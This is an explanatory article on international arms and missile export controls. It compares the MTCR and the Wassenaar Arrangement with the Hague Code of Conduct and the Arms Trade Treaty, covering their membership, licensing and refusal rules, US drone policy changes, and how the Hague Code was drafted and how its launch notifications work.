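# The Hague Code of Conduct and the Arms Trade Treaty as open counterparts to export-control clubs

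## Four arrangements and who belongs to them

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement are groups of states that coordinate what they let their companies export. The MTCR covers missiles, drones, and the parts and know-how that go into them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and civilian technology that armed forces can also use. Two related agreements are open to every state. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which dates from 2002, is a public pledge of restraint and openness about missiles. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since 2014, requires its members to weigh the risks of an arms export before they approve it.

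The MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement are supplier clubs whose members coordinate export controls and admit a newcomer only if every existing member agrees. The Hague Code and the ATT are open to any state. The MTCR and the Hague Code deal with missiles, while the Wassenaar Arrangement and the ATT deal with conventional arms. A state can belong to any combination of the four.

### The two supplier clubs

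The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to curb the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members widened the aim to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR calls itself "an informal political understanding" and has no formal secretariat. Its members agree on guidelines and a common list of items that exporters need a licence to sell abroad, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. The strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg over at least 300 km.

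The MTCR has grown from 7 members to 35, but the growth has nearly stopped. Bulgaria joined in 2004, India in 2016, and no country has joined since. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) described a stalemate over new admissions. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members tend to consider whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation and whether it enforces effective export controls. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia are formal "adherents", which apply the rules without being members.

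The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, a committee that Western governments created in 1949, largely to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. In 1996, after the Cold War, 33 states including Russia founded the Arrangement with the broader purpose of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive technology anywhere. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), members keep one list for munitions and another for dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The machines that print circuits onto computer chips are an example.

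Technology can also leave a country without a physical shipment. Export lawyers call this an intangible transfer. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives know-how, design files and some remote technical assistance as examples.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names them all, and the head of its secretariat, Molnár, gave the same number in August 2026 in *General Debate Statement* (2026).

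### The two open instruments

When the Hague Code appeared, no formal international rule stopped a state from developing, buying or selling ballistic missiles. The MTCR restrained only the exports of its 33 members. *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Kerr's report on the launch, traces the idea to MTCR members in 1999. They wrote the draft, and the European Union took it over to bring in other states. At The Hague on 25 and 26 November 2002, 93 countries signed up. The organizers had invited every UN member except Iraq, which joined in 2010.

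A state that joins the Code, called a subscribing state, promises "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but it may keep the missiles it has and build more. Its practical duties are to send the other subscribers an annual declaration outlining its missile and space-launch policies and its launches, and a pre-launch notification before it fires a ballistic missile or a space launch vehicle (a rocket that puts satellites into orbit and shares much of its technology with ballistic missiles). The Code has no inspections and no penalty for a subscriber that sends nothing, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*.

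Qatar became the 145th state to subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct in March 2024, and the number was still 145 in August 2026, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still urges all other UN members to subscribe, as part of an effort to include every country that diplomats call "universalization".

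The UN General Assembly adopted the ATT on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it. It sets common standards for the trade in conventional arms. The central standard is the export assessment, a risk test that Article 7 requires governments to carry out before they authorize an export. The treaty also aims to stop the diversion of arms to unauthorized users or uses.

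States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) have ratified or acceded to it and must obey it, while signatories have signed but not ratified it. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), from the members' August 2026 conference in Geneva, counts 118 States Parties and 25 signatories. The Secretariat's *Treaty Status* counts another 52 states that have neither signed nor joined the treaty.

Of the four arrangements, only the ATT creates duties in international law. The Hague Code is politically binding, so a government that breaks its public commitment may face embarrassment or retaliation but has not broken a treaty. The two clubs also rest on political commitments, so a state cannot tell from an arrangement's openness whether it would be legally bound.

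National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that most changes to the European Union's list of dual-use items reflect decisions that the clubs took by consensus. The EU list is law, so companies must follow it. A chipmaking firm in the Netherlands, for example, needs a licence to export a listed machine, even though no treaty obliged the Dutch government to list it.

### Coordinating suppliers and setting a rule for all

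A supplier club can work without most of the world's states as long as it includes all those that make the goods. If they all refuse a buyer, the buyer has to build the item itself or go without. The club is less effective when a serious producer is outside it. China, which is not a member of Wassenaar, now makes semiconductors and quantum computing components that could have military uses. Wassenaar members consider foreign availability when they decide what to list, because there is little point in controlling an item that anyone can buy from a non-member.

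An open instrument applies to any state that joins, whether or not it has anything to sell. The Hague Code applies to a state's own missile programme, which the MTCR does not cover. But an open instrument's text has to be mild enough for a very mixed group of governments to accept. Richard Speier, a former US Defense Department official, complained to Kerr in 2002 that the Code left out cruise missiles, was softer than the MTCR on space rockets, and would encourage states to "venue shop" for the weakest regime. Several of the countries that worried him most had not signed anyway. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, was less troubled by the low turnout among those countries, because he thought it better to know who was serious than to have members who cheat.

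Speier's fear about venue shopping has not come true among the MTCR's own members. Joining the Code does not release them from the MTCR's guidelines, and 34 of the 35 members, all except Brazil, belong to both. His concern is more plausible for states outside the MTCR that might have accepted its stricter rules but settled for the Code instead. But the MTCR has admitted only one country in over twenty years, so for most of these states membership was never a realistic alternative.

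### Why outsiders call the clubs discriminatory

The members of an export-control club write a list that affects what everybody else can buy. Outsiders can get a vote on it only if every member consents, including any rival that would prefer to keep them out. In the case of missiles, the members may also hold and develop the weapons whose spread they are trying to prevent.

China has made the complaint most fully. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it. It has never applied to join Wassenaar, according to a diplomatic source in Vienna cited by The Star. In 2022 its foreign ministry said these regimes still had an "inadequacy in inclusiveness and transparency" and accused certain countries of trying to turn them into a new CoCom.

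The clubs can answer part of this charge. The MTCR's guidelines make no distinction between exports to members and exports to non-members, and membership does not entitle a country to another member's technology. Wassenaar publishes its lists, which Molnár calls "a public good" that any country can use. Its rules are less even-handed than the MTCR's, however, because members report to one another on their transfers to countries outside the group. Equal treatment of buyers, where members practise it, answers a complaint about trade, but not one about who writes the rules. As more outside countries copy the lists, more of them follow rules they had no part in drafting. China itself has taken some of its controls, including those on drones, from the Wassenaar list.

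Any state could join the Hague Code, but MTCR members had written the first draft, and some states still objected to how it was negotiated. Pakistan called the negotiation "discriminatory" in 2002. Iran voted against a UN resolution on the Code in 2008 to protest that the talks had taken place outside the United Nations and without all the interested countries. The ATT is less vulnerable to this objection because the General Assembly voted on its text.

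### Ten states against the four arrangements

The entries below come from the two clubs' membership lists, the ATT Secretariat's status page, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's list of subscribing states. Israel's first entry draws on NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

| State | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Hague Code | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member since 1987 | Member | Subscribed 2002 | Signatory; says it will not become a party |
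| China | Outside; applied in 2004 | Outside; never applied | Outside | State Party |
| Russia | Member since 1995 | Member | Subscribed 2002 | Outside |
| India | Member since 2016 | Member since 2017 | Subscribed 2016 | Outside |
| Brazil | Member since 1995 | Outside | Outside | State Party |
| Pakistan | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Israel | Outside; follows the rules informally | Outside | Outside | Signatory |
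| Iran | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Germany | Member since 1987 | Member | Subscribed 2002 | State Party |
| South Africa | Member since 1995 | Member | Subscribed 2002 | State Party |

The United States and China have nearly opposite memberships. The United States belongs to both clubs and subscribes to the Hague Code, but on 18 July 2019 it told the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party to the ATT. China is a party to the ATT but belongs to none of the other arrangements in the table. Each has criticized the other while belonging to an instrument that the other has declined to join. In August 2026 the United States led about forty countries in calling for advance notice of long-range missile launches, a month after China had tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific and given a few governments only hours of warning. China's ambassador replied,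 correctly, that the Hague Code did not bind his country.

Four of the ten states, China, Pakistan, Israel and Iran, are outside both the MTCR and Wassenaar. Open instruments ought to matter most to these four, since they can join them without a vote by existing members. None of the four has subscribed to the Hague Code. China has joined the ATT, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The Code's five subscribers in this table are the same five states that belong to Wassenaar, and all five are also in the MTCR.

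On the full lists, 111 states subscribe to the Code but are outside the MTCR, so the Code is broader than the ten states chosen for their political weight suggest. Many of the 111, such as Andorra, Tuvalu and the Holy See, have no missiles to declare, so their subscriptions strengthen the Code as a norm more than they add to the information its members exchange.

The ATT has 81 States Parties outside Wassenaar, including China, and 37 of Wassenaar's 42 members have also joined it. Of the other five, the United States, Türkiye and Ukraine have signed the treaty but are not parties, and Russia and India have not signed.

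## How the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement control exports

Suppose a firm in a member state wants to sell a navigation unit to an aircraft company in a country outside both the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The firm applies to its own government for a licence, because neither club issues them. The government checks the unit against its control list and decides whether to approve the sale. If it refuses, it tells the other members. A rival firm in another member state may then apply to sell the same buyer a similar unit, and the two clubs treat this second application differently.

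### From the control list to a decision

A change to a club's list has no effect on a firm until the firm's government writes it into national law, which can take most of a year. Wassenaar members held their 2022 plenary, or annual meeting, on 30 November and 1 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, brought the results into American law with *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), a rule published on 18 October 2023. In the meantime, firms in two member states can be working from different lists.

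An item on no control list may still need a licence. Under the MTCR guidelines, a government must require one if it has told the exporter that the item may be meant for a system to deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell its government. Officials call these rules "catch-all" controls.

MTCR and Wassenaar governments consider different factors when deciding whether to approve an export. An MTCR government looks at the buyer country's missile and space programmes and at how much the item would add to them. If the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the government needs assurances from the buyer's government that nobody will modify the item, copy it or pass it on without permission. Wassenaar focuses on the build-up of conventional forces. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) include non-binding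 questions for licensing officials about the buyer's military doctrine, its territorial disputes and the risk that it will use the weapons to violate human rights. One question is whether the buyer is ordering more than it plausibly needs, since a surplus may point to diversion or an attempt to copy the design.

### When another member has already refused

When a government refuses a firm an export licence, Wassenaar's reporting rules depend on how sensitive the item is. The dual-use list has two annexes for the items that worry members most, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. The reports cover only sales to non-members, and members keep them confidential.

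| Item | What members report about refusals | What members report about sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dual-use items | Combined figures, twice a year | Nothing routine |
| Items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each refusal within 60 days, with the buyer, the stated use and the reason | Combined figures, twice a year |
| Conventional arms in eight categories | No set procedure | Deliveries every six months, with the quantity and the recipient |

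Another member can still make the sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement says explicitly that one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A government that approves an "essentially identical" deal within three years of the refusal has to tell the other members within 60 days, but only if the items are on the two sensitive annexes. Because the notice comes after the approval, the government that refused may learn about the sale too late to object.

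The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, which date from before 2013, describe the MTCR's "no undercut" policy. When the United States refuses a licence, it notifies the other members, and they have agreed to consult it before approving the same or a similar item for the same end user. The policy does not cover refusals of unlisted items under catch-all controls, although many governments take those refusals into account anyway.

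Accounts differ on how far the policy goes. Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, writes in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (CSIS, 2025) that all members agree to deny an export once any one of them has denied it. The Bureau's version, a duty to consult, is more likely to be right because it comes from an office that handles the notices and fits the published guidelines. The guidelines leave every transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. They provide only for members to exchange information and do not mention undercutting.

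Even a duty to consult changes the incentives. A government that refuses a sale costs one of its own companies money, and the refusal achieves nothing if a competitor in another country fills the order. Under the MTCR, the government can at least explain its reasons to the other country's government before the order is filled, and share any intelligence it is willing to disclose, whereas under Wassenaar it has to rely on that government having read the refusal notice and taken it seriously.

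### Category I and the presumption of denial

The MTCR's list, called the Annex, has two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and their major subsystems, such as rocket stages. It includes space launch vehicles and scientific sounding rockets as well as ballistic and cruise missiles. Category II contains less sensitive parts, materials and dual-use equipment, and complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. The navigation unit in the example would probably be in Category II.

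The two numbers come from a US Defense Department working group in June 1983. Richard Speier, the former official who later criticized the Hague Code, described their origin in a history of the negotiations that CSIS quotes. A nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the 300 km range on the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre where it expected such missiles to appear, and allowed for launchers well behind the front line.

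For Category I items, the guidelines prescribe a "strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer wants the item for. A government may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", after getting binding undertakings from the buyer's government, and must itself take responsibility for making sure that the buyer uses the item only as stated. The guidelines rule out any export of factories for Category I systems "until further notice". Governments consider Category II applications case by case, but the strong presumption to deny also applies if the government judges that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

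The thresholds depend on what a system can do, which a sales brochure may not show. A drone that carries less equipment can carry more fuel and fly further. For example, suppose a drone can lift 900 kg of fuel and payload combined and burns 1 kg of fuel per kilometre. Its maker sells it with a 200 kg camera, which leaves 700 kg for fuel and gives it a range of 700 km. A buyer could replace the camera with a 500 kg warhead and still fly 400 km, so the drone is in Category I. If it could lift only 700 kg in total, the same warhead would leave enough fuel for 200 km, and the drone would be in Category II. The calculation is harder for rockets, but they can also fly further with a lighter warhead.

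### The MQ-9 before and after September 2025

The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American military drone, can carry much more than 500 kg and fly much further than 300 km, so the MTCR's text classes it as a Category I system. A government that receives a request for one should start with a presumption of refusal. That presumption has always allowed exceptions, and the United States has sold Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all MTCR members.

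The MQ-9 is also slow, and American governments have used low speed as grounds for loosening export controls on drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces US proposals, beginning in 2017, to relax the rules for some drones. A 2018 version would have moved slower drones into Category II. The United States repeatedly revised its proposals in response to other members' comments but did not get the change it wanted. In July 2020 it announced that, in its own licensing, it would treat Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 km/h as Category II. Christopher Ford, the State Department official who defended the decision, presented it as a national way of implementing the presumption of denial, but the policy's purpose was to lift that presumption from these drones.

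In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration took a different approach, based on the buyer. Its guidance allows more flexible, case-by-case review for "certain partners with strong export control systems" (quoted in Wilson and Swope, 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*), and covers Category I missiles and space launch vehicles as well as drones. According to CSIS, the guidance kept the presumption of denial in principle and continued to exclude production facilities.

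On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration went further, but only for drones. The State Department said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. Officials now judge MQ-9 drone sales case by case under the general US policy on arms transfers. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would allow Saudi Arabia, which is not an MTCR member, to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

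The 2020 policy had already exempted drones as slow as the MQ-9 from the presumption of denial, so it is not obvious why the Saudi sale still needed the 2025 change. Karako's account offers a possible explanation, which is that the 2020 policy left the details to the State Department's non-proliferation offices, and their process added delays and conditions. If he is right, the practical effect of the 2025 change is to move the decision to reviewers with different habits.

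The MTCR's text has not changed. An MQ-9 is still a Category I system under the Annex. The other 34 members have not agreed to the US interpretation, but they have no procedure for overruling it because the guidelines leave the final judgement to each government.

The Commerce Department's drone rule of 13 August 2026 mostly concerns smaller drones. As the law firm Steptoe explains, it raises an endurance threshold from 30 minutes to 3 hours. Most drones that stay up for less than 3 hours and fly less than 300 km can now go to most destinations without a licence. The rule keeps the stricter controls, including the Category I threshold, on drones that can fly 300 km or more. It also keeps stricter controls on small drones carrying certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. The rule does not apply to MQ-9 sales, because the State Department controls exports of military drones.

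Supporters of these changes think the old policy was self-defeating. Karako argues that American refusals to sell encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drone and missile industries and opened the market to China, which sells without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones in February 2022, and he blames the MTCR for the absence of American ones. He also credits the regime with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil while the United States and its allies dominated the technology.

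Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could become a precedent for relaxing the rules on missiles with conventional warheads. His prediction seems right so far, since the January 2025 guidance covers missiles and Karako wants a presumption of approval for close allies. It is harder to say whether more drone exports will help anyone deliver weapons of mass destruction. Some experts fear that buyers will convert drones into cruise missiles, while two reports from RAND, a US research institute, played down that risk. The Congressional Research Service calls the new policy's effect on proliferation uncertain.

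### Consensus, Russia and controls outside Wassenaar

The United States acted alone on drones because changing the MTCR's text requires every member's consent. Wassenaar has the same rule. Any member can therefore block a new entry on the control list, though none can veto another's sale. Any member can also block a candidate for membership that meets all the published criteria. For Wassenaar, these include producing or exporting arms or industrial equipment, using the club's lists as a reference for national controls, and enforcing those controls effectively.

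Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member, in 2022. Its commitment to the dual-use list was always looser than most members'. According to a footnote in the founding text, Russia and Ukraine regard the list as a "reference list".

Russia's membership also makes the reporting rules awkward. Members have to report refusals only when the buyer is in a non-member state, so a government that refuses to license a machine for Russia has no Wassenaar duty to report it. If it refuses a sensitive sale to a suspected Russian front company in a non-member state, it has to notify the other members, including Russia.

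The larger problem is controlling new technology. Members proposed controls on emerging technologies in 2022 and 2023, but some did not get unanimous agreement, according to Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an online encyclopedia article. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so the public cannot check who objected to what, though Western governments and analysts mostly blame Russia. Some members adopted the controls anyway, including Spain in 2023. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. It waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them. Wilson and Swope call the emerging practice "Consensus Minus One". Hamamoto (2026), in *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, an article on a Japanese company's website, describes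 the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom as going beyond the club's agreed controls in this way.

These controls are faster to adopt, but they lack Wassenaar's duty to report refusals, which applies only to items on the agreed list. A government that refuses to export a quantum computer under a purely national rule need not report it, so a member that never adopted the rule can supply the buyer without knowing about the refusal. The participating governments could set up their own system for reporting refusals, but they would then be running a second club alongside the first.

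Wassenaar members still update their control lists. At the plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, members including Russia agreed to change entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's statement on the meeting does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips among the changes. Members still seem able to agree on technical corrections by consensus, while controls on the most contested technologies are settled outside the Arrangement. Members also reviewed pending membership applications, but the statement announced no admissions. The next plenary, which will mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary, is due in December 2026.

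The MTCR has the same problem with Russia, whose membership Wilson and Swope call "very notional". They want the other members to find a way to make decisions without Russia or to form a separate group. A separate group would be easier to run, but it would look more like the Western bloc that outsiders already accuse the clubs of being.

### The complaint at the United Nations

China has taken its complaint about the clubs to the UN General Assembly, where it promotes a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution's supporters object to export restrictions that go beyond what non-proliferation treaties require, because these can keep civilian technology from developing countries. In 2024 the Assembly adopted it by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of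 Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Pakistan and Cuba joined China in making general statements on it. The United States, the United Kingdom and India, all members of both clubs, requested the votes.

The complaint has real support, since 105 of the Assembly's 193 members voted for the peaceful-uses resolution, but that is well short of a consensus among the states outside the clubs. In the same session, the Assembly backed a resolution on the Hague Code by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. Many governments that support the peaceful-uses resolution evidently do not object to missile restraint itself.

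The clubs reply that they do not obstruct civilian trade. In the founding text, Wassenaar's members pledge not to impede "bona fide civil transactions" and describe membership as open without discrimination to states that meet the criteria. The MTCR says its controls are not meant to hold back peaceful aerospace programmes or economic development. It argues that they make suppliers more willing to sell, because a supplier that trusts the buyer's undertakings has less reason to fear diversion.

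This reply describes the rules more accurately than it describes how governments have applied them. Wilson and Swope, who want looser controls so that the United States can sell more to its allies, say that Washington generally did not use the MTCR's exemption for peaceful space programmes. It treated launch programmes that began after 1987 as missile programmes, even in countries with good non-proliferation records, and declined to encourage new ones even among MTCR members. Their account supports much of the outsiders' complaint, though they have no sympathy for China's position.

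The exporting governments had a technical reason for caution, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. That reason applies to every buyer, but the United States now offers exceptions to partners it selects. In 2022, before the two American changes of 2025, SIPRI was already treating unilateral reinterpretations of the guidelines as a problem for the MTCR's legitimacy.

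## How the Hague Code was drafted and what its subscribers report

The members of the MTCR knew in the 1990s that outsiders questioned their right to set rules for missiles. Smith (2017), in *The Hague Code of Conduct*, gives this as one reason they began work on the Hague Code. They hoped that more widely accepted norms would give their controls more legitimacy.

The controls were also becoming somewhat less effective. They had cut off several missile programmes from Western technology, and Argentina ended its Condor programme in 1990. But the MTCR restrains only its own members. According to Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, North Korea copied Soviet-built Scud missiles obtained from Egypt, then sold the means of producing them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. In August 1998 it launched a longer-range rocket, the Taepodong, over Japan. MTCR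 members began looking for ways to reduce the demand for missiles as well as the supply.

Earlier proposals for a global rule had failed. In 1987 the Soviet Union suggested extending the INF Treaty to every country. Under that treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The US government later studied the extension and rejected it, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Canada reportedly proposed a worldwide ban on medium-range missiles in 1993 and dropped it in 1995, when no other MTCR member supported it. In June 1999 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a Global Control System for missiles as an alternative to American missile defences.

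Several European members had their own ideas that year. Britain's idea, a politically binding code of conduct, became the basis for a common approach once the United States stopped opposing such schemes. Van Diepen oversaw missile non-proliferation policy at the State Department at the time, so his history has an insider's detail and sympathy for the drafters' choices.

### Drafting inside the MTCR

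At their October 1999 plenary in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, MTCR members agreed to consider new measures. By the following spring they favoured a code, but there was some doubt that the MTCR should write it. Ahlström's *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles* describes a fear that other countries would reject the code because it came from the MTCR. The members went ahead because they wanted a quick result, which ruled out the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and because no other international forum had the technical expertise.

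The Dutch government, which chaired the MTCR that year, wrote a draft, and the members approved a first version in Helsinki in October 2000. Finland, the next chair, sent it to other countries for comment. Most replies were vague because governments did not want to engage with the text until they knew what process would follow. A round table with 53 non-members in Warsaw in May 2001 produced more useful comments. The MTCR approved a final draft in Ottawa in September 2001 and ended its formal role. France, Spain and Denmark, all MTCR members, continued the work with the backing of the European Union.

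The MTCR gave up control of the text on the condition that any amendment would need consensus and the Code would have a fixed launch date. EU governments had already decided in July 2001 that an international conference should adopt the Code no later than 2002.

The draft of the Hague Code stood unless everyone agreed to change it, a rule Ahlström calls "reverse consensus". A single supporter of a clause on launch notifications could therefore keep it in, whereas in an ordinary consensus negotiation a single opponent can hold up the whole agreement until the others remove the clause. The fixed date also prevented objectors from delaying the Code, so a government that was still unhappy could only stay out.

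The drafters were this cautious because they had watched some governments try to weaken export controls during the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and try harder in talks on biological weapons that were still going on. They worried that a hostile state would hold the missile code hostage in the same way. But the two conditions also made the outcome look settled in advance, as Ahlström observes, and this strengthened the old complaint about who writes the rules.

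The Ottawa plenary had promised negotiations "open to all states on the basis of equality". The 86 countries that met in Paris in February 2002, and the 96 that met in Madrid in June, could comment on the text but did not formally negotiate it. France revised the draft between the two meetings. After Madrid, Denmark consulted governments including China, India, Israel and Egypt, then issued the final version. Only countries that planned to subscribe could attend the launch in The Hague in November, a Danish official told Kerr, so nobody there wanted to reopen the text.

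### What the outsiders changed

Countries outside the MTCR got some changes, mostly in tone. The Code gained a preamble that begins with the subscribers' commitment to the UN Charter. Ahlström thinks this was partly to reassure governments that feared someone might use the Code as a pretext for military action. A passage asserting "similarities" between space-launch and ballistic missile programmes was removed. The heading "Confidence building measures" became "Transparency measures", perhaps as a gesture to states that had wanted no such section.

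The biggest change to the MTCR's draft was the removal of its section on cooperation, which offered benefits such as subsidized satellite launches to states that gave up ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. Several delegations in Paris criticized the section as weak and ambiguous and asked for firmer promises. France instead took it out. All that remains is a line in the preamble saying that subscribers "may wish to consider" cooperating with one another.

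Van Diepen gives another reason for the retreat from incentives, saying that the drafters did not want to help countries whose missile programmes worried them. The two explanations are compatible, because an offer generous enough to satisfy the critics would probably have seemed dangerous to the drafters.

China asked for a more substantial change, which would have made the transparency measures voluntary, but the EU-led drafters refused. The Danish official said the change would have "watered down the code", though he conceded that the measures were already "of a rather general nature".

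Ahlström asks whether a longer process with formal negotiations would have brought in more of the states that mattered most. Almost 60 countries from outside the MTCR joined at the start or soon afterwards, but Libya was the only one whose participation was especially desirable. The alternatives have not fared well. Russia presented its Global Control System to experts from 46 countries in March 2000 and got a lukewarm response. In May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), noted in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* that there was still no treaty limiting the proliferation, acquisition or use of missiles.

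India stayed out in 2002 but joined in 2016, although the substance of the Code had not changed, which also suggests that the text was not the only obstacle. Smith thinks that the unresolved disputes from the drafting have "festered ever since", and the haste surely lost the drafters some goodwill, but a slower process would probably not have produced any agreement. Van Diepen considers the method successful enough to have served as the model for the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003 and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism of 2006.

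### What subscribers promise

The drafters ruled out a treaty early on because it would have needed verification rules and national ratification. In Ottawa the MTCR members removed any wording that suggested a legal commitment, but the Code does not say that it is non-binding. To join, a government sends a diplomatic note to the Austrian foreign ministry and pays no fee, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events*.

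The promise of "maximum possible restraint" applies to the development, testing and deployment of ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It includes reducing existing stocks "where possible". Ahlström describes this as the first general commitment in a multilateral text to cut such missiles, but each government decides for itself what is possible. At the launch, the United States declared that the promise did not limit its right to take the steps its national security required.

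The code was deliberately loose. Countries that rely on missiles for their defence would have rejected a total ban, but accepting missiles for everybody would have encouraged their spread.

Subscribers also promise not to help ballistic missile programmes in countries that "might be developing or acquiring" weapons of mass destruction in breach of disarmament and non-proliferation treaties. Because India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on Ahlström's reading a subscriber could assist their missile programmes without breaking the Code. He explains the wording as an attempt to let those three countries subscribe, though only India has done so.

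The Code is less strict about space launch vehicles than the MTCR's guidelines, which start from a presumption of refusal for many of the same rockets. Under the Code, a subscriber must exercise "the necessary vigilance" when it considers helping another country's launch programme, because such a programme can hide work on missiles. Even this wording went too far for several governments that wanted a clear line between space rockets and missiles. Subscribers also undertake to join or abide by three UN space treaties, which cover the use of outer space, liability for damage and the registration of objects in orbit.

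The remaining commitments concern information.

| What a subscriber provides | Ballistic missiles | Space launch vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, once a year | An outline, with "relevant information" on missile systems | An outline, subject to commercial confidentiality |
| Sites, once a year | Test-launch sites on land | Launch sites on land |
| Past launches, once a year | Number and generic class in the previous year | Number and generic class in the previous year |
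| Planned launches and test flights | A notification before each one | A notification before each one |
| Visits | No specific provision | Voluntary invitations to international observers |

The annual declaration covers policies rather than programmes so that a country without missiles also has something to declare. The Code does not define "relevant information" about a missile system, so each government decides what to include. Visits to launch sites have been rare. Norway hosted visitors at its Andøya site in 2004, Japan at its Tanegashima space centre in 2005, and France at its spaceport at Kourou in French Guiana in 2011 and 2022.

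The text includes a disclaimer that these measures do not "serve as justification" for the programmes they cover. Some MTCR members had worried that a country of concern would subscribe, file its reports and then claim that its missiles were approved under the Code. Ahlström finds the logic of the disclaimer debatable, since no universal norm treats acquiring ballistic missiles as unjustified.

### How a notification reaches the other subscribers

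Suppose Japan, a subscriber, plans to put a satellite into orbit from Tanegashima. Before the launch, it sends a notification that includes:

- the generic class of the rocket
- the planned launch notification window, meaning the period in which the launch may take place
- the launch area
- the planned direction of flight

Japan submits this information through a restricted website, where the other 144 subscribers can read it. Austria manages the website as the Code's "Immediate Central Contact", in effect its secretariat, but has no mandate under the Code to verify the information it passes on. If a neighbour then detects a rocket rising from the announced area, in the announced direction and period, it has good reason to think it is seeing a satellite launch and not an attack. China is not a subscriber, so it cannot learn about the launch from the website.

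A notification for a missile test contains the same four items, which do not include the payload or the expected impact point. The provision also sets no minimum notice period, so a government could give notice an hour before the launch and still comply with the wording. In August 2026, after China's test over the Pacific, the US-led *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range missiles and space rockets.

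In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile launch. In December 2000 the United States and Russia signed a memorandum that provided for notifications before and after launches through a joint data centre. The Code's drafters at first planned to copy this system almost entirely. When the two governments were slow to put it into effect, the drafters settled for a general provision that subscribers could develop later.

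The delay affected American reporting too. At the Code's launch, US under secretary John Bolton said that US notifications and declarations would follow the 2000 memorandum's system, which was not yet operating. He also reserved the right to launch without notice in wartime. In *The HCoC at Twenty*, Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022) say that bilateral agreements between powers such as the United States and Russia are an obstacle to notifications under the Code. Governments that already notify each other have less reason to notify the other subscribers, who do not benefit from the bilateral exchange.

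### How many subscribers file their reports

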